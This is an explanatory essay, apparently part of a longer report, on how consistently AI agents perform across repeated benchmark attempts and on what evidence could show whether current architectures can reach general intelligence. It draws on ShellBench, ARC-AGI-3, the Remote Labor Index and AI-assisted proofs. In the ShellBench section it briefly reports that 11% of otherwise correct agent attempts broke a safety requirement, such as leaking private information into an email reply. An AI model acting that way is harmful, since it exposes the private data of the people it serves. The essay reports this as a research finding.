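Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but the effect of rewording requests varied widely between models. The newest models were generally a little less sensitive to rewording. One possible reason that rewording caused more trouble than technical faults is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, but nothing alerts it when it misreads a request.

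Because this measure compares averages, it can miss changes on individual tasks. Suppose an agent is given ten tasks and solves tasks 1 to 8 with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with the new wording. It succeeds 80% of the time in both cases and gets a perfect robustness score, even though the result changed on four tasks.

The family scores in *Humanity's First Exam* would reflect those changes, but its variants often differ in their pictures and correct answers as well as their wording. Neither study therefore shows how often a customer's wording alone turns a right answer into a wrong one.

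### Everyday tasks in a messy folder

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a folder of emails, receipts, calendars and other files, some of which are out of date or contradictory. Across most of the tasks, the median folder has 188 files.

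The researchers combined 19 models with five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. They left out one of the 95 combinations and ran the other 94 three times on each task at each of three effort settings, or 84,600 attempts in all. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, typically seven or eight. The repeated attempts came out as follows:

| Result of three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | All models |
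|---|---|---|
| Passed all three | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| Passed one or two | 26.3% | 33.4% |
| Passed none | 24.9% | 40.1% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on single attempts, 62.5%. If its attempts had been independent and the risk of failure had been the same on every task, it would have passed a task on all three attempts only 24% of the time. Its failures clustered, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, and it failed about a quarter of the tasks on all three attempts.

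GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of tasks at least once in three attempts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) incorrectly describes this result as an accuracy of 75% that dropped to 49% on repetition. The 75% already includes repeated attempts, which raised it above the single-attempt rate.

GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, was also more consistent. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 65% all three times, compared with 44% for all models together. Part of that difference arises because a model that is more likely to pass each attempt is also more likely to pass all three.

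The strict scoring lowers all these numbers. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. The task required those files, so these were real failures, but someone who only wanted to know where to eat would have been satisfied with far more of the answers than the 26% that passed.

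Other failures are harder to excuse. Of the attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 11% broke a safety requirement, such as one to keep private information out of an email reply.

An AI judge graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and Koc (2026) warns in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge may have caused some of the variation between attempts. If a judge wrongly failed even 2% of the requirements that an agent had met, a flawless answer to a task with eight requirements would fail 15% of the time, and a perfect agent would pass all three attempts only 62% of the time. In a check of 278 individual requirements, the judge agreed with human graders on 90%. Koc and colleagues chose that sample to include enough passes and failures of each type, so the disagreement rate across all the grades may be higher or lower.

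### Lagging behind, or hidden by the tests

Rabanser and colleagues think that developers need to work on reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the models improve. The group expects both to remain true for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how safely a company can use them.

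The opposing view is that reliability rises with ability, and that harder tests and strict scoring hide this. The tests do favor difficult tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* includes only prompts that some model had failed, and ShellBench's task reviewers looked at trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 when considering difficulty. If test designers replace each solved task with a harder one, even the best agents will look inconsistent every year. METR's 50% time horizon is an even clearer case, because by definition a model fails half of the tasks of that length, however long the horizon becomes.

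Harder tests can't explain the results of Rabanser and colleagues, though, since their old and new models did the same tasks. The two sides are partly measuring different things, because solving more tasks doesn't by itself raise an agent's consistency score. A hospital that wants to know how likely an agent is to do a job correctly every time needs a measure that includes accuracy, such as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

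### One test, several generations

Kelly and colleagues also ran 11 older models on *Humanity's First Exam*, which allows a comparison between generations on identical questions. It would be unfair to use GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because both were on the panel whose mistakes determined which prompts the researchers kept. None of the following models was on it:

| Model | Solved at least once in 4 | Solved 4 times out of 4 | Family score (all 16) |
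|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 81.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 76.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, the share of prompts that the model failed in all four attempts fell from 8.5% to 1.6%, and the share that it failed at least once fell from 18.1% to 4.2%. Both fell by a factor of four or five, so reliability improved about as fast as ability. The share that it solved in some attempts but not others also fell, from 9.6% to 2.6%, so the model became more consistent as well as more accurate. In the cheaper Luna line, neither ability nor reliability improved between generations.

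This is good evidence that more capable models are more reliable on easy questions. The gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because the prompts were selected partly using GPT-5.5's mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol may share some of its weaknesses.

The gains also don't necessarily carry over to agents. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Sol passed 54.7% of single attempts, while the older GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. At their highest tested effort, GPT-6.2 Sol still trailed, 59.6% to 63.0%. Koc and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller gap in particular could be due to chance. Even so, the newer model's better score on easy questions didn't guarantee a more dependable assistant.

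Whether users notice an improvement depends on the tasks they give the models. A company that uses agents for the same simple task year after year should see fewer failures with each generation, but one that gives each new model the hardest work it can manage may see about as many failures as before.

### How reliable people are

Nobody has given people the same repeated test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, four people tried each original question once, using only pen and paper or a plain text file. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that remained in the final test, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. All of the top 12 models did better on single attempts, although their averages also include the variants, which no person tried.

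A person with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each attempt would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since people's errors may cluster as the models' do. Even so, people might not score close to 100%, although the questions are easy.

People and models also find different questions difficult. Among the questions the researchers originally considered, people did best on those with pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the opposite. A person checking a model's work might therefore quickly notice that it miscounted the mugs in a picture but miss an error in a logical deduction.

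The main results of ShellBench and of Rabanser and colleagues compare models only with one another, so it is unknown whether a human assistant with the same 188 files would meet every requirement in all three attempts. Testing this would be difficult because people remember their earlier attempts, while a model starts afresh. Researchers could instead give each person several variants of a task, some days apart, and grade the answers by the same rules used for the models.

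## What evidence would settle whether current architectures can reach general intelligence

One success would show that current architectures can reach general intelligence, provided that people had agreed beforehand on what counts as success. Showing that they can't is much harder, because even if every system so far failed the agreed test, a larger or better-trained system of the same kind might pass it. A mathematical proof could rule that out, but the attempt by Iris van Rooij and colleagues does not work. Skeptics therefore have to rely on patterns of failure, and their case is stronger if they say in advance which failures would matter.

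Researchers have not yet agreed on a test for general intelligence. They use at least three definitions of it, and a system could meet one while falling far short of another.

### Three definitions

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the player who needed 50 games is more intelligent. His full formula is long, but at its core is a ratio that he averages over many tasks:

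$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the data it receives while learning the task. A system meets this definition if it can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. These include general knowledge, reasoning, vision and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

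OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

A bright ten-year-old might do well by Chollet's definition but could hold almost no job. A system that had mastered every existing occupation before its release, but could never learn a new one, would do badly by it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. It also notes that neither Chollet's definition nor an ability profile specifies whether it is enough to do well on tasks set by someone else.

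### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score in the annual competition on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

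The third version consists of small video games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to experiment to learn what the keys do, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge should help little.

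The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ moves and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limited bonus for needing fewer moves than the person. An AI that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

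Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's advertised claim that people can solve all the games is therefore true only of people as a group. A typical person would probably score less than 100% across the whole set.

OpenAI's models improved very quickly on this test:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
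|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In another review, Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

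The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted setup preserves the private reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI argues that the adapted setup matches how it trains its models and how customers use them. The same two features had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder reports had scored 7.8% on the standard setup.

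ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the standard setup for fair comparison between companies, and because it expects a future AGI to be able to win under those conditions. A person playing this way would forget everything after each move except a page of notes. That seems harsh, although the model can make its notes as detailed as necessary.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapted setup can't play a game without a model and contains no hints about the games. Some researchers do build harnesses with such hints. With one from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another, presumably because the strategies people had built into it suited only some games. The adapted setup, by contrast, brought GPT-6 Astra close to 100% across a whole set of private games.

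The 100% is therefore a fair result for a current architecture with memory. The 70.3% is closer to what the model can do when it has to choose what to remember itself. GPT-6.2 Astra also had reinforcement training, so neither is a result for a bare next-token predictor.

Even a perfect score wouldn't fully meet Chollet's definition, because the test counts the moves in each game but not the vast amount of text the model learned from beforehand or the computing it uses between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt and $5 more for each game they finished. Developers may also have trained their models on games that resemble those in the test. The Foundation suspects that something similar happened with earlier versions of the test, because Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number code for colors in its reasoning although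 the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not call the model an AGI. Much of what people have to learn lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of these games.

### Paid work and the ability profile

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the economic definition more directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

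In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, although it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can learn unfamiliar games quickly and still fail most freelance projects.

A score above 50% would still not meet OpenAI's definition, because the index leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on talking with clients or cooperating with a team. EconoTimes (2026) adds that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, so the ARC scores do not show whether the model meets the company's standard.

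Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at just under 60% on the ability profile. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The ten abilities have equal weight, so a model that scores zero for memory storage cannot get more than 90% overall. An examiner might give credit for notes that an agent saves in a file, but would then be testing the whole system instead of the model.

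### AI proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematical results from late 2026 are the best evidence that current systems can do some intellectual work that no person had managed, though the amount of help people gave them varied widely.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result on a related problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

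The next day, Lean's users and developers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The specification gap, which often causes trouble in ordinary software, was small here because experts had written and vetted the statement before the proof existed.

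Alpöge guided the work closely. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science, summarizes a report that Alpöge spent months working with Claude. He says he began with an easier setting and then steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. But he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The result therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but nobody knows whether either could have done it alone.

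Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that if you can stretch and bend a space into the four-dimensional sphere without tearing it, you can also do so smoothly, without creating kinks. An internal OpenAI model found "exotic" spheres for which this fails. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

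OpenAI's papers give two separate proofs. One uses lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is delighted that this proof follows a program the three helped develop. Lean has checked only the other proof, so Morrison has invited people to use their own AIs to formalize this one. In this proof, the model completed research that people had begun, which is also how most human mathematicians work.

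Other results needed less guidance. According to Anthropic, when Claude wrote its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But mathematicians had already published a proof in the 1990s, so Claude did not have to discover whether the theorem was true or why. In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 new mathematical results, and Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt.

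These achievements refute the claim that such systems can only repeat or rearrange what people have written, unless "rearrange" is defined broadly enough to include most of human mathematics. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because mathematics has a large written literature and an exact test of correctness. Months before the proofs appeared, *ARC-AGI-3* described these as the two conditions under which reasoning models do well.

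They also do not show that the model alone is enough. The system that proved the Riemann hypothesis included a model with reinforcement training, a proof checker and an expert, Alpöge. Researchers could test what each part contributed by changing one at a time. They could give the same prompts to a base model with only pretraining, withhold the proof checker, or replace Alpöge with someone who knows little number theory. If a weaker model fails with the same tools and the same expert, the stronger model must have contributed something important, though the success would still be that of the whole system.

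### Predictions that named a limit

Some skeptics have made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" that learned from text would never know this. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly, which shows that text contains more physics than LeCun thought. His broader argument about the physical world still holds, since describing how an object on a table moves is much easier than physically clearing the table.

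Before ARC Prize launched its third test, its researchers made a more careful prediction. They expected that an AI might eventually solve the games but would need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize itself reported that this prediction failed. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* argued that neural networks have no built-in tendency to reason systematically, and cited their persistent difficulty with the ARC tests as what this theory predicts. That difficulty had largely disappeared by the end of the year. But the paper had also described techniques that improve systematic reasoning as "auxiliary hypotheses", so its defenders can attribute the new scores to such techniques. ARC scores can't test the theory if low scores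 count as support for it and high scores can't refute it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from the same month, drew a narrower, better-supported conclusion, that the systems of the time could not generalize robustly across the ARC versions. That was correct in March, but one model now scores above 95% on both of the newer versions.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has been unusually willing to name tests. In an open letter to Elon Musk in May 2022, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029:

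- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus's predictions run until 2029, and the one about proofs has fared worst so far. Claude produced its version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, although one theorem, however hard, doesn't show that it can handle "arbitrary proofs". The prediction about the cook has held so far. Whether the others have held depends on what "reliably" means.

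During the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for recording where objects were and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this extraordinarily vindicating, because he has long campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. The notation does suggest that explicit symbols are useful. But Astra wrote the symbols as ordinary text, and Marcus's critics could argue that this supports the view that a language model can develop them without a separate symbolic component. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model's design to rule out such a component, and Marcus himself complains that nobody outside the company knows how the system works.

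Marcus also expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be verified. The evidence so far fits this prediction. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. On ShellBench, the test with the messy folders, GPT-6 Astra failed about a quarter of everyday tasks in all three attempts. But "many problems" is too vague to test, since all systems, including human assistants, have some.

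Other predictions are too vague to test. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI" without specifying which ideas would count as new. The statement is true but trivial if preserving a model's reasoning between moves counts, whereas if only a replacement for the transformer counts, it is a strong claim that nobody can check until someone builds an AGI. Similarly, the 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI did not have to name a date or a test.

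Vague predictions can't be proven wrong, so counting failed predictions makes skeptics who made specific ones look worse than those who didn't. To be useful, predictions from both skeptics and optimists should name a system, a test, a score and a date. For example, a follower of Richard Sutton could predict that no model whose weights stay fixed after release will score above 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028.

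### Observations that would decide the dispute

An observation helps to decide between two views only if one of them makes it much more likely than the other. Suppose a skeptical theory gave a 5% chance that an AI would match people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 within a year, and its rival gave 40%. Someone who had considered the two theories equally likely should, after the test fell, give the skeptical one a probability of

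$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} \approx 11\%$$

By the same reasoning, another great proof would now change few minds, because most skeptics already accept that models excel at mathematics. The following observations would be more informative:

| Skeptical argument | Would count against it | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | A model trained only on text reasons about unfamiliar objects as well as one that also learned from images | The text-only model stays behind however much text it reads, and catches up once it gets images |
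| Language models learn too little about the physical world (LeCun) | A robot controlled by a language model cooks for weeks in kitchens it has never seen | Robots that predict abstract descriptions can do this, but robots with language models and similar training data can't |
| A model that is fixed after training cannot learn as people do (Sutton) | An agent with only saved notes learns a new job over six months about as well as a trainee | The agent stops improving after a few weeks, while trainees continue |
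| Learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | Each new field of work requires only moderately more data and computing | The data and computing required grow exponentially as the range of tasks widens |
| Scaling current approaches is not enough (most respondents in the AAAI survey) | Scores on new kinds of task keep rising with computing until they reach human level | Scores level off below human level despite a hundredfold increase in computing |
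| Models do well mainly where a program can check the answer (Marcus) | In blind comparisons, clients rate AI's business advice as highly as they rate its code | Mathematics and programming keep improving, but such advice does not |

Some of these observations would refute an argument without settling whether current architectures can reach general intelligence. For instance, finding that a text-only model needs images would not rule out current architectures, because many current models already use images.

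It is already feasible to test whether an agent learns on the job. An insurance company could hire ten trainees to handle claims and run ten copies of an agent alongside them for six months. The agent's weights would stay fixed, but the copies could save notes. Every month, the company would give the same claims to these copies and to a fresh copy without notes. If the experienced copies mishandle 2% of claims after six months and the fresh copy mishandles 6%, the agent has learned something useful from its notes. If both mishandle 6%, it has learned nothing useful, even if it was better than the trainees on the first day.

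The comparison with a fresh copy is necessary because a model may start with so much knowledge that it never looks like a beginner. The job should also include rules or customs the company invented recently, so the model cannot have read about them. If the developers retrain the model during the six months, the trial no longer tests an agent that relies on notes.

A plateau is harder to identify. Pretraining at OpenAI barely improved for almost three years, perhaps because the company had failed to scale it up, and then improved quickly. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that the architecture had reached its limit would have been wrong. Flat scores are evidence of a limit only if developers added computing power and data, and only if the test still had room for improvement. A model that has already solved every ARC game cannot show further progress on that test. The same plateau at several companies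 would be stronger evidence, since one company may have made a mistake.

Even if performance clearly plateaued, a better training method for the same network might still improve it. But after several years of failed attempts with much more computing power, most people would reasonably stop expecting such a method. Their evidence would be repeated failure, as it was for perpetual-motion machines before physicists understood why they can't work.

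### What no benchmark can settle

Suppose that a system passes every test in the table. Someone could still deny that it understands anything.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but few people would call it intelligent. The example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding. No real machine could store all those replies, though, because there are far more possible passages of just twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. A system that reliably answers new questions must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking them up.

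Researchers can examine what a network has learned by probing its internal structure. Probes found a map of Manhattan inside one network and none in another, a difference that didn't show up in their route-finding scores. Such evidence can persuade anyone who thinks that understanding means having an accurate internal model. It can't persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, or membership in a community of speakers who hold one another responsible, unless that person also explains what internal structure would show either.

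In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, they write, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. If a machine produces proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution may no longer be a sure sign of new insights.

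They are concerned with whether people understand the mathematics, but their point also applies to Claude. When a person proves a great theorem, we infer that they understand it, because nobody has found a way for a person to prove one without understanding it. That inference depends on experience with people, so it is less secure for a system that works differently.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. No individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades to write and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects it to take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. If so, AI proofs would be like some human proofs in that no one person fully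 understands them.

Part of the question is testable. People who understand a proof can usually explain its main idea, adapt it to a related problem and say which steps would fail if an assumption changed. Researchers could ask Claude to do the same, and test whether graduate students who studied its explanation could then solve new problems. The first attempts to explain the Riemann proof were incomplete. Two days after it appeared, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument still rested on thirteen hypotheses that the guide did not prove.
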